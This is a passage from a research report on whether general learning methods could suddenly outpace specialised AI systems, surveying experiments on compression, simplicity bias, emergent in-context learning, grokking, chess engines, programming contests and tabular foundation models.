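| LZMA2 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 100.0 |
| FLAC | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 | 107.8 |
| PNG | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 100.0 |

Chinchilla, a model from DeepMind, beat the specialised formats on both images and speech. The paper's abstract reports even better compression, to 43.4% of the original size for images and 16.4% for speech. The small transformer did well on Wikipedia but more than doubled the size of the images and speech. Delétang and colleagues think the large models succeeded through in-context learning, by picking up the patterns of each piece of data as they read it. They consider it possible but unlikely that the training text included images or sound encoded as characters.

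The specialised formats were not very strong baselines here. LZMA2, a general-purpose compressor, compressed images slightly better than PNG and speech slightly better than FLAC.

The language models lose their whole advantage if their own size counts, because Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes and each dataset was only one gigabyte. An upper limit on the complexity of the images has to include those 140 gigabytes. But for the question of transfer it is reasonable to leave them out, because the model was fixed before it saw the images and couldn't have been adjusted to fit them.

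Later experiments suggest that this kind of transfer is limited. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained much smaller models on 165 gigabytes of text, images, sound or a mixture. A model trained on all three compressed each kind almost as well as a model trained on that kind alone, although it had seen only a third as much of it. Even when the models' own size was counted, the best ones compressed new sound recordings to 49% of the original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. But none of the models beat standard compression programs on a kind of data missing from its training.

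Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) tested large text models on audio again in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*. Delétang and colleagues had used 8-bit sound, which has only 256 loudness levels, while CDs use 16 bits, or 65,536 levels. On LibriSpeech at 16 bits, Llama 2 made the files 1.64 times smaller, while FLAC made them 1.74 times smaller. Llama 2 compressed the audio less than FLAC did on 11 of the 12 datasets in the main comparison, so the earlier success with speech doesn't extend to most realistic recordings.

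Long and colleagues also trained transformers directly on sound. These beat FLAC by an average of 18% on 16-bit recordings but did 9% worse on 24-bit music, possibly because the finest details of such recordings are mostly noise. On most of the sound datasets, a single model trained on all of them did about as well as separate models. It compressed LibriSpeech by a factor of 2.10, compared with 2.11 for the separate model. On commercial 16-bit music it only matched FLAC, while the separate model did slightly better.

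Together, these results are stronger evidence that a general learning algorithm is possible than that a general trained model is. The same kind of network, trained in the same way, can learn the patterns of text, images and sound, but it usually has to see examples of each.

### Tasks that need a different bias

The simplicity bias of standard networks is not ideal for every task. It depends heavily on the activation function, a function that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) automatically designed a new activation function for each of more than 20 datasets. They repeatedly trained a network, tested it on held-out data, and adjusted the activation function to improve the result.

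The new activation functions brought almost no improvement in recognising objects and digits in images. When the search started from ReLU, it ended with a smoothed version very similar to one already in wide use. Researchers seem to have found a nearly ideal bias for these tasks by trial and error.

The results changed when Teney and colleagues used the same images but asked the network to output the class as a number. The network then had to jump from 3 to 8 between two images that may look similar, instead of just giving them different labels. Standard networks did worse on this version of the task, and the new activation functions clearly helped by making abrupt changes easier to learn. So the best bias for the same data can depend on how the task is posed.

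Tables often involve abrupt changes too. For example, a small change in a date can turn a weekday into a weekend. On 16 tables, standard networks generally did worse than methods based on decision trees, but new activation functions closed the gap. The ideal amount of complexity varied from table to table.

Teney and colleagues measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls between training examples, which is different from the length of a program. "Charge more at weekends" is a very short rule, but it makes the output jump every Saturday. Their results therefore show that what is simple for a standard network may not be simple for a programmer, but they don't rule out short descriptions of these tables.

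The method can also count in favour of general-purpose learning, because one automatic procedure found a suitable bias for each dataset, though it needed data from the task or a related one.

### Whether simplicity explains generalisation

Ebtekar and colleagues agree with Goldblum and colleagues that real datasets share structure, but ask "low complexity relative to what, and why?" Their first concern is that almost any preference can count as a preference for simplicity if the language is chosen to suit it. The claim that real data are simple is therefore empty unless the language is chosen independently of the data.

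They illustrate this with the number rules from their toy model of evolution. Suppose that in the first three examples, the rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. The obvious guess is that it leaves every number unchanged, so 0 should become 0. But the formula *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9, with the remainder taken after division by 19, also fits these examples and turns 0 into 9. A learner could consider only the 361 formulas of the form *ax* + *b*, or only the 361 that begin with *x*³ − 4*x*². The two lists are equally short, so their size gives no reason to prefer the obvious guess.

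Goldblum and colleagues have a partial answer. They used an existing programming language and compression programs, which nobody had designed around their datasets, and the compression was far too large to be a coincidence. This is strong evidence that the data are not uniformly random, but it doesn't show that program length is the best way to describe what the datasets have in common.

The second concern is that Goldblum and colleagues rely on simplicity having worked on past datasets, and expecting it to work on future ones is itself an inductive step. The version of the no-free-lunch theorem for learning from earlier problems shows that past success can't justify that step without a further assumption. This matters more to a philosopher who wants a foundation for induction than to an engineer who is willing to assume that next year's data will resemble this year's.

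Sterkenburg lists the papers by Goldblum, Mingard, Delétang and their colleagues among those that use Solomonoff induction to help explain deep learning. He doubts that the theory can help, because its regret guarantee does little to justify Occam's razor. If simplicity explains why networks generalise, the evidence for this has to come from experiments.

The experiments by Mingard and colleagues support a causal role for simplicity, but only for a kind of simplicity that suits networks. The cellular automaton rule 30 has an 8-bit description, yet the networks that Finzi and colleagues trained on it learned nothing useful. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers do limited computation for each input, which prevents them from running many short algorithms that would generalise well. A pattern therefore has to be both short to describe and easy for the network to compute. Mingard and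 colleagues suggest that the success of networks in many sciences reflects something deep about the natural world, but their experiments can't show why nature would produce patterns of this kind.

### One learner or a choice among many

Goldblum and colleagues argue that cross-validation could automatically choose a learning method to suit the data, a choice people usually make themselves. They imagine choosing among 100 million models by testing each one on 20,000 held-out examples. With 99% confidence, the chosen model's error on new data would be less than 3.4 percentage points above its error in the test. (The formula they use gives a smaller gap, of 2.4 points.) Having so many models adds little to the gap because it depends on the logarithm of their number.

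Goldblum and colleagues point out that a nearly state-of-the-art image model can fit into 280 characters of code, and suggest that tens of thousands of examples would be enough to choose among all programs of that length. This seems optimistic, because at 8 bits per character there are 2²²⁴⁰ such programs, and with 50,000 examples the same formula allows a gap of about 12 points. Training all of them would also be impossible, and the researchers call even the search through 100 million models impractical.

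In a more realistic experiment, they combined two image networks. GoogLeNet is a small network that does well on small datasets, while ViT is a larger one that does better on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The combined system averages their outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger network. They also tried Swin, another large network. The table shows the percentage of test images each system classified correctly.

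| System | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Swin | 74.7 | 64.2 | 83.6 |
| GoogLeNet and ViT | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| GoogLeNet and Swin | 93.8 | 75.4 | 83.2 |

Each combination came close to the better of its two networks on every dataset, although adding ViT lowered the score on CIFAR-100 by about three points. One system can therefore handle both small and large datasets if it is flexible but prefers simple solutions. However, all three datasets consist of photographs, and researchers had already designed the component networks for images.

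A program that trains many models and keeps the best is technically a single learner, and it could be very general. But it can only be as good as the best model it trains. Cross-validation can identify that model, but someone has to invent it first. This kind of generality could therefore grow gradually as people add better models, without any single decisive discovery.

None of these experiments could identify a single best learner, because they compare networks only with chance, standard compression programs or a few other networks, and an untested method might beat them all. The experiments support a moderate version of the one-algorithm argument's first premise, in that one broad bias is useful for text, images, sound and many tables of data. But they also make it less likely that this bias is still undiscovered, since small, ordinary networks have it before any training. A future discovery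 would have to add something else, such as a better bias for the patterns that current networks miss or a much more efficient way to learn.

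## Experiments in which general learning appears suddenly during training

When a trained network learns a new task from examples in its input (in-context learning), it runs a learning algorithm that no programmer wrote. Gradient descent produced that algorithm during training.

In small experiments, models sometimes abruptly develop a general learning algorithm of their own during training. If that also happened in large systems, an ordinary training run could produce the kind of algorithm that proponents of the one-algorithm argument expect a person to discover.

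### From memorising tasks to learning new ones

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, tried to train a general-purpose learner. They made the thousands of tasks they needed from MNIST's handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the images with a random formula and shuffled the ten labels, so every 3 in one task might be labeled 7. A transformer read up to 100 images from one task, each followed by its correct label, and had to predict the next image's label. On a new task, it could succeed only by inferring from the examples how the images matched the labels.

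The result depended on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, the network memorised them all, and giving it more examples didn't help. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task they came from, so more examples helped, but only on the training tasks. Once there were at least 8,192 tasks and the network was large enough, more examples also helped on new tasks, including some made from pictures of clothing. A network that processed only one image at a time never made this change.

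Near the boundary, Kirsch and colleagues trained many copies of a small network from different random starting weights. At about 6,000 tasks, some copies became memorisers and others became general learners, with almost none in between. The change was smoother when they trained on the clothing pictures.

General learning could also appear abruptly during training. In one run, the error hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. But this plateau disappeared when Kirsch and colleagues gave part of every training batch the same assignment of labels. The network memorised that easy case first and then progressed smoothly to general learning. They suspect that natural data, including language, contain many such easy cases. If so, the plateau and sudden drop arose partly because the tasks were unnaturally uniform.

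The network learned a general but weak algorithm. The table shows the network's accuracy on the hundredth image of a new task, after training on scrambled digits. Random guessing would score 10%. VSML is an earlier system with more of the structure of a learning algorithm built in.

| Learner | Digits | Clothing | Japanese characters | CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
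| Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 |
| Gradient descent | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| VSML | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 | 17.5 |

With only 99 examples to learn from, the transformer beat ordinary gradient descent on all five collections, and VSML beat both. In another experiment, the researchers first passed the images through a network already trained on a large set of photographs. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 45%, so prior knowledge of photographs helped far more than the choice among the three learners.

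### How many tasks are enough

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied the same change in a setting where the best possible answers are known. Each task has eight hidden numbers. Each example has eight inputs and a total, which is made by multiplying each input by its hidden number, summing the results and adding a little noise. The network sees up to 16 examples and predicts each total from the earlier examples.

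Two strategies are possible. A memoriser compares the examples with every set of hidden numbers from training and averages the sets that fit, which gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks. Ridge regression, a standard statistical formula, estimates the hidden numbers directly from the examples and is the best strategy for new tasks.

The network behaved like the memoriser with up to about 64 training tasks, and became more like ridge regression with more. To look for a threshold, Raventós and colleagues gave it more examples of the same tasks. The extra examples made it more like the memoriser when there were fewer than roughly 16,000 tasks. When there were more than roughly 33,000, they made it more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have lowered its training error. For any fixed amount of data, the change was smooth. It became steeper with more data per task,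 and the researchers infer that it would be a true jump only with infinitely many examples of each task.

The threshold also depended on the network and the problem. A smaller network needed only about 2,000 to 4,000 tasks. The threshold roughly doubled when the problem went from 8 hidden numbers to 16, and again from 16 to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. A network can therefore learn a whole family of tasks from a modest sample of them.

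But the tasks still belong to one family. The network learned to find weighted sums, and nothing in its training would help it filter spam. We would expect this from the theorem by Ebtekar and colleagues on learning from earlier problems, since new tasks are learnable only if they resemble the old ones in a way the learner is disposed to use. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes 480 networks trained on tasks that varied in number and similarity. Networks could handle tasks far outside their training range only once that range, measured as an angle, reached about 120°. Making the networks deeper did not lower this threshold.

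### Why the change can be sharp

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that networks trained on three kinds of task behaved like a blend of a memorising predictor and a generalising one. In their model, the weight of each predictor depends on how well it fits the training data and how complex it is. Each added task makes the memoriser more complex, but not the generaliser. A network biased towards simplicity therefore behaves more like the generaliser when there are many tasks, but long training can shift it back towards the memoriser, because the memoriser fits the training tasks slightly better. With three adjustable numbers, this model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly.

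A blend like this can change quickly even if its causes change steadily. Suppose the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of generalising rises steadily from −5 to 5. The generaliser's share of the blend then goes from under 1% to over 99%, and about three quarters of that change happens in the middle two fifths of the period.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence followed one of a set of random tables, which gave the probability of each symbol coming after each other symbol. The networks first learned to predict from how often each symbol had appeared. When trained on enough different tables, they then switched abruptly to counting what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, which works for any table. When trained on few tables, they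 instead moved gradually towards recognising the tables they had memorised.

The abrupt switch happened when a two-part mechanism called an induction head formed. One layer records which symbol came before each position, and the next layer uses those records to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and identify what followed them. Each part is of little use alone, which may help explain why the ability appears suddenly.

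General learning can also disappear later in training. When trained on an intermediate number of tables, Gibson and colleagues' networks generalised to new tables for a while, then switched to relying on memorised ones. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives the same order of events mathematically for a simple model of documents. In that model, the general phase lasts longer when the training tasks are more diverse.

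### Training on the output of random programs

All of these networks were trained on a narrow family of tasks. The widest family a computer can supply is the output of random programs. If a network trains on sequences from many sources and minimises its loss perfectly, its predictions match those of a mixture of the sources, weighted by how often each was used. If the sources were random programs, with short ones more common, the network would perform a version of Solomonoff induction with limits on program length and running time.

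Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with a seven-instruction programming language. Each random program ran for at most 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols. The trained networks predicted the output of new programs fairly well. Larger networks did better, but all the networks were less accurate on the output of longer programs. The transformers showed only a small gain in accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The researchers note that a random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but nobody will ever draw that program by chance.

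Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) replaced chance with a search in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. A generator network writes programs, and a learner network trains on their output. The generator earns a reward when a program's output would push the learner further in the direction it has already been changing. Random noise gives no consistent push, and patterns the learner has mastered give almost none, so the reward favours new patterns that build on old ones.

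Neither network trained on any natural data, yet the learner got better at predicting web text, images, music, speech and DNA. The improvement was slow and predictable, with no jump. The part of the learner's loss that training could remove fell as a power of the computation used. For web text the exponent was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about a quarter of that part, and halving it would take about 280 times as much.

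Cowsik and colleagues also trained networks on programs drawn from a fixed random distribution, as Grau-Moya and colleagues had done. These networks improved much more slowly than those trained on the generator's programs. Among 164 million random programs, the only recognisable mathematical sequences the researchers found were arithmetic ones like 1, 3, 5, 7, whereas the generator was producing Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences within about 500 rounds. Both methods were equally universal, in that they could reach exactly the same programs, so the generator's advantage came from searching more efficiently.

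The learner could also pick up some new tasks from examples. It reached almost 100% accuracy at reversing strings and learned to add two numbers after about eight examples. Training on artificial grammars, designed by hand to resemble language, still gave better results on text and code but worse results on images and sound.

Self-play also gave later training a head start. A network that began with it needed 421 million tokens of image data instead of 588 million, not counting the computation spent on self-play. Its advantage was much smaller by the end of training. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used some web text and DNA to choose the training settings. They don't expect the method to replace natural data, because a network can learn facts about a particular world only from data that comes from it.

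Other groups report similar transfer. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model that never trained on real text but could infer some of a language's structure from its input. In *PRECOCIAL* (2026), an automatic search found programs whose output was useful as early training material. Programs selected for their effect on puzzles helped with language about as much as those selected for language. But on new datasets, the best program from the search did no better than one written by hand.

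In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to execute random programs step by step. It could then execute programs written by people, including one for binary multiplication. This supports Hassabis's description of such networks as approximate Turing machines. But the transformer received each program as input, whereas a learner has to find the program itself.

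Even a very good imitation of the ideal predictor can fail badly in unusual cases. Li and Teng (2026) construct an example in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Their predictor is ideal except after one particular opening, which has a probability of one in a billion. After that opening, it gives every digit a 50% chance for the next million digits. This adds at most a thousandth of a bit to the average error, so practically no benchmark would detect it. But on a source that always starts with that opening, a million predictions are no better than chance. Li and Teng prove that the extra error is small when averaged over all sources but can grow exponentially with the complexity of a single one.

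Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that in-context learning in large language models may be a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good prediction and compression are not enough evidence for this, since any capable predictor would show both. The experiments fit both views, because they show that training on programs teaches patterns that carry over to other data, but they don't show that the networks weigh programs by length.

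### Delayed generalisation

A network can also start to generalise long after it has memorised its training data, which researchers call grokking. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), Power and colleagues first documented it in 2022 on tasks such as modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. A network trained on some of the sums soon gets all of those right but fails on the rest. After a long period of further training with no visible benefit, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises suddenly to nearly 100%.

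Anyone who watched only the accuracy on unseen sums would have had no warning of the jump. But the network learns only one kind of arithmetic, so grokking shows that generalisation can be sudden, not that it is broad.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) explains that language models mostly see each piece of text only once, which makes it hard to say when they have finished memorising. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* by tracking exposure to short phrases that carry a grammatical contrast, such as "the cats sleep" against "the cats sleeps". They found delayed generalisation for all five grammatical phenomena they examined. The delays occurred separately for particular rules of grammar, while the model was learning many other things.

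### Whether abilities emerge abruptly

A related dispute concerns model size. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed abilities that seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear suddenly above some size. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers score the models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that jumps in all-or-nothing scores tended to disappear when they used smoother measures of the same performance.

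Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer, and the test counts only perfect answers. If the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 50% to 70%, the score rises only from 0.1% to 3%. It then reaches 35% when *p* is 90%, and 90% when *p* is 99%. On a graph of the score, the ability seems to appear suddenly, even though *p* improves steadily.

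Someone who tracks *p* can therefore forecast the rise in the score. The rise still matters. A bank has no use for a sum with one wrong digit, so the model's practical value may also jump when most of its answers become entirely correct.

Scoring doesn't explain every case, though. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the variety of words the model used, changed at the same point in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a different metric and prompt, and looking for an internal mechanism behind it.

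Recent work suggests that both sides were partly right. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports the view that networks learn many separate skills, each abruptly but at different times, so the total error falls smoothly. Larger networks acquire each skill sooner on average, but chance also plays a part, as it did in which of Kirsch and colleagues' networks became general learners. Altering a few of a network's attention heads could also bring out an ability before it arose naturally, which supports the idea that the missing piece was small.

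If a model has thousands of skills, suddenly gaining one hardly affects its overall performance. A sudden jump in overall performance would require many skills to depend on the same missing ability. In-context learning is the most plausible candidate, because a model can use it on almost any task.

### From the training run to the calendar

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, shows that a single training run can progress much faster than a field has historically. It started with random moves, knew only the rules, and learned by playing against itself. Within about three hours it played like a human beginner. After 36 hours it had passed through the whole human range and overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After three days it won 100 games out of 100 against that version. DeepMind described the learning as smooth throughout, so the improvement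 was fast but not discontinuous.

Progress looks different when measured by calendar date. The table gives DeepMind's ratings on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1 of winning. The final rating is for a larger version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days.

| Program | Public date | Rating | Gain over the previous version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | October 2015 match | 3,144 | |
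| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 |

The rating of the world's best Go program rose by 327 Elo points in about nine months, about a third as fast as in the previous ten months. AlphaGo Zero's three-day climb from beginner to champion added little to the record because earlier programs had already reached that level. If no strong Go program had existed before, those three days would have produced an enormous jump.

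Thresholds in model size or task count also have to be converted into time. If an ability develops while computation grows by a factor of *w*, and developers multiply their computation by *g* each year, the change takes log *w* / log *g* years. With *g* at 4, that is two years if *w* is 16 and less than four months if *w* is 1.5. In Raventós and colleagues' experiment, the crossover stretched from about 64 tasks to about 33,000, a factor of roughly 500. A developer who doubled the number of tasks every year would need nine years to cross it.

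However, developers don't increase computation continuously. If each new model uses ten times as much as the last, a change that takes less than a tenfold increase can happen entirely between two releases. Users would then find an ability missing from one model and fully present in the next, although intermediate models might have shown it developing.

A new algorithm could shorten the timeline much further. When progress depends on building more hardware, it moves along the curve only as fast as the hardware arrives. An algorithm that runs well on existing hardware could cover the whole curve in a single training run, as AlphaGo Zero did. That would produce a discontinuity only if the result were also far better than what existing systems could already do.

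## Comparisons of general and specialised systems

Some AI systems are built with decades of expert knowledge about a single domain. A new general learner would be far ahead of all existing systems only if it could beat these too. Researchers have compared general and specialised systems in several domains, and the results depend on what "general" means.

A general learning method may produce a separate model for each domain, whereas a general trained model, such as a large language model, handles many tasks by itself. Other systems are general only because they pass each task to a suitable specialised tool or combine the answers of several tools. If a language model plays chess by calling a chess engine, for example, its wins are mainly evidence of the engine's ability.

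### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that methods that can use ever more computation end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

Rich Sutton argues that researchers usually plan as if the available computation were fixed. Adding domain knowledge is then one of the few ways to improve a system, and it does help at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, a simpler method that can use the extra computation overtakes the knowledge-based one. He names search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation.

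In one of his examples, a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, researchers once programmed systems to look for edges and simple shapes. Neural networks now learn what to look for and keep only a few built-in assumptions, such as that the same pattern detectors are useful everywhere in an image.

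Sutton's claim is about the long run, so a specialised system that leads today doesn't refute it. This makes the claim hard to test, because a defender can always say that the general method needs more computation. Sutton also chose examples in which general methods had already won. In one of them, the 1997 defeat of the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, search was only part of the winning method. IBM's Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of moves, but it judged positions with a complex handwritten formula, as Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen note in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026).

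### Chess

DeepMind's AlphaZero is a clearer victory for a general learning method. Silver, Hubert and colleagues adapted AlphaGo Zero's method to play chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). They used the same settings for all three games, except for one noise level, which they scaled to each game's typical number of legal moves.

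AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search then explores possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried. The program uses this search to play games against itself. Training then pushes the network's probabilities towards the moves the search explored most, and its estimates towards the actual results.

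In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, which scored positions using handmade features such as king safety. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest. It also beat the champion shogi program by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws.

The four hours of training took a lot of computing power. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate practice games and 64 newer ones to train the network. During the match, AlphaZero ran on four AI chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, which are hard to compare because the hardware is so different.

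AlphaZero also needed a separate network for each game, so only the method was general. The method relied on a perfect simulator. The rules of chess fit into a short program, so a computer can play as many practice games as its owners can afford, but nobody has a comparable simulator for running a hospital.

AlphaZero's match score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points over Stockfish. According to the 2021 release notes for Stockfish 14, Stockfish had improved by about 80 points a year over the previous five years. By this rough comparison, AlphaZero's lead equalled a little over a year of Stockfish's progress.

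Stockfish's developers achieved some of that progress by borrowing from the general method. They trained version 14's neural network partly on billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. In 2024, they removed the handmade evaluation from Stockfish 16.1. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they used hundreds of billions of training positions, all scored by a Leela network.

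The borrowing made Stockfish stronger. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the program's titles in the main championship for chess engines. Stockfish beat Leela by one game in the final that ended in February 2019, then failed to win two of the next three titles. It has won all 12 since, beating Leela in ten of the finals. In the 2025 final, it won 36 games, lost 21 and drew 43.

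Sutton was right about evaluating chess positions, where learning has completely replaced the handmade formula. But the strongest chess program still uses a search tuned for chess, and its network takes inputs that people chose, such as pairs of pawns, so knowledge of chess can still help a learned system.

Large language models are much weaker at chess than these engines. *LLM CHESS* (2025) estimated a rating of about 758 for OpenAI's o3 on its low-effort setting, only slightly above the average player. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues reported ratings of 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, on a scale where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Both companies had newer models by then. The two papers estimated ratings differently, so the numbers give only a rough idea of the improvement.

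Bhaskar and colleagues also built their own model, QUEEN, which reached 2697 with about a thousandth as many parameters as the largest models. They connected a Leela network to a small language model that had little or no training in chess, and improved the result over seven rounds. In each round, the model analysed the positions after its best candidate moves, combined these analyses into a better explanation of the original position, and trained on that explanation.

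QUEEN's knowledge of chess comes largely from the Leela network, and its ability to explain moves in English comes from the language model. The Leela network is a specialised model, but a general learning method produced it. So the fact that QUEEN outperformed the big language models is evidence against general trained models, but not against general learning methods.

### Programming contests

In programming, a general model overtook a specialised one within one model generation. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compared the reasoning models o1 and o3 with o1-ioi, a version of o1 that OpenAI had specialised for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics.

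They first gave o1 extra training on hard programming problems. They also designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit. It split each problem into its official subtasks and generated 10,000 solutions for each subtask. It ran the solutions on test inputs written by the model, grouped those with identical outputs, and ranked the groups. It then submitted up to 50 solutions per problem, the same limit that human contestants had.

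The table gives the ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests.

| System | Codeforces rating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 808 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting solutions that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points. The largest part of the gain came from the simplest step, rejecting solutions that failed the sample tests. But o3 scored 1,051 points higher than o1 without any handmade selection procedure for programming.

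At the Olympiad itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, when a gold medal required about 360. Submitting 50 randomly chosen solutions would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362, so it had often found good solutions without being able to identify them. OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems. o3 generated about a thousand solutions for each problem and scored 396 points by submitting the 50 that had used the most computation.

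OpenAI's staff also saw that when a fast solution was hard to verify, o3 often checked it by writing a slow but simple program for the same problem and comparing the outputs. The specialised procedure had used a similar idea, but o3 learned its version through reinforcement learning. This fits Sutton's advice to build in only the methods of discovery and let the system find the rest.

The result mainly shows that a handmade advantage can become obsolete quickly when the underlying models are improving fast. It doesn't show that specialisation is useless, because o3 had much more training computation than o1, and the o3 version tested on the Olympiad also had more recent training data. Nobody reported a score for a contest-tuned o3, which might have beaten the ordinary o3. The general training of o3 also probably included many programming problems, so the domain was not new to it.

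A general model can also write a specialised program to do a task. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave language models one hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The programs by the top model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of their games against three of the best human-written programs. The time limit was one reason for the low score. The strongest predictor of a model's overall score was how many practice games it had played against strong opponents during the hour.

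### Tables of data

Gradient-boosted decision trees have been one of the strongest standard methods for tables, such as lists of loans or flights. This method builds many small trees of yes/no questions, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors. It starts from scratch on every table. In the experiments by Teney and colleagues, tree-based methods generally beat standard neural networks on tables.

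Foundation models for tables, by contrast, are transformers trained in advance on an enormous number of tables. Given a new table, they read the labelled rows as examples and predict the missing labels without further training. The networks in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments with scrambled digits work in much the same way.

These models took the lead quickly. *TabArena* (2025) selected 51 datasets as representative from 1,053 candidates and tested 16 models on them. Neural networks and foundation models roughly matched or beat boosted trees, though the foundation models were suited only to small tables. By September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), TabArena's top ten were all foundation models or automated systems that tune and combine many methods.

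The advantage was greatest on small tables. In *TabPFN-2.5*, Prior Labs (2025) reported that its foundation model beat XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on every classification dataset with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On larger datasets, with up to 100,000 rows, it won 87% of the time. Both programs used their default settings. Prior Labs develops the model, but *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review of credit-risk methods, found something similar. A later version of the model beat CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, on 13 of 14 datasets about whether borrowers default and 6 of 7 about how much lenders lose when they do.

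Boosted trees learn only from the table they are given, whereas *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) estimates that two leading foundation models were trained on between 40 billion and more than 100 billion rows. The paper's own small models, trained on 6.4 billion rows, did worse than those two. The difference in data between trees and foundation models helps explain why the foundation models' lead is largest on small tables. A table with 500 rows contains little information, so training on other tables helps a lot, but 100,000 rows may be enough for the trees to find most of the patterns without it.

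The extra data can be synthetic. *OmniTabBench* (2026) describes models such as TabPFN as pretrained on tables that a program generated. People have to design that program, so human knowledge of what tables are like still matters. It enters through the training data instead of the learning rule, which is only partly what Sutton recommended. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* suggests that the leading models' more advanced designs also contribute to their lead.

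Systems that combine many methods are also strong competitors. One of the best is AutoGluon, which tunes many models and combines them. TabPFN-2.5 matched the accuracy of an AutoGluon version that took four hours and included an earlier TabPFN among its models. TabPFN-3.5 beats a newer AutoGluon version by 130 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons, and takes a fifth of the time. These times cover fitting and prediction on each table, but not the foundation model's earlier training.

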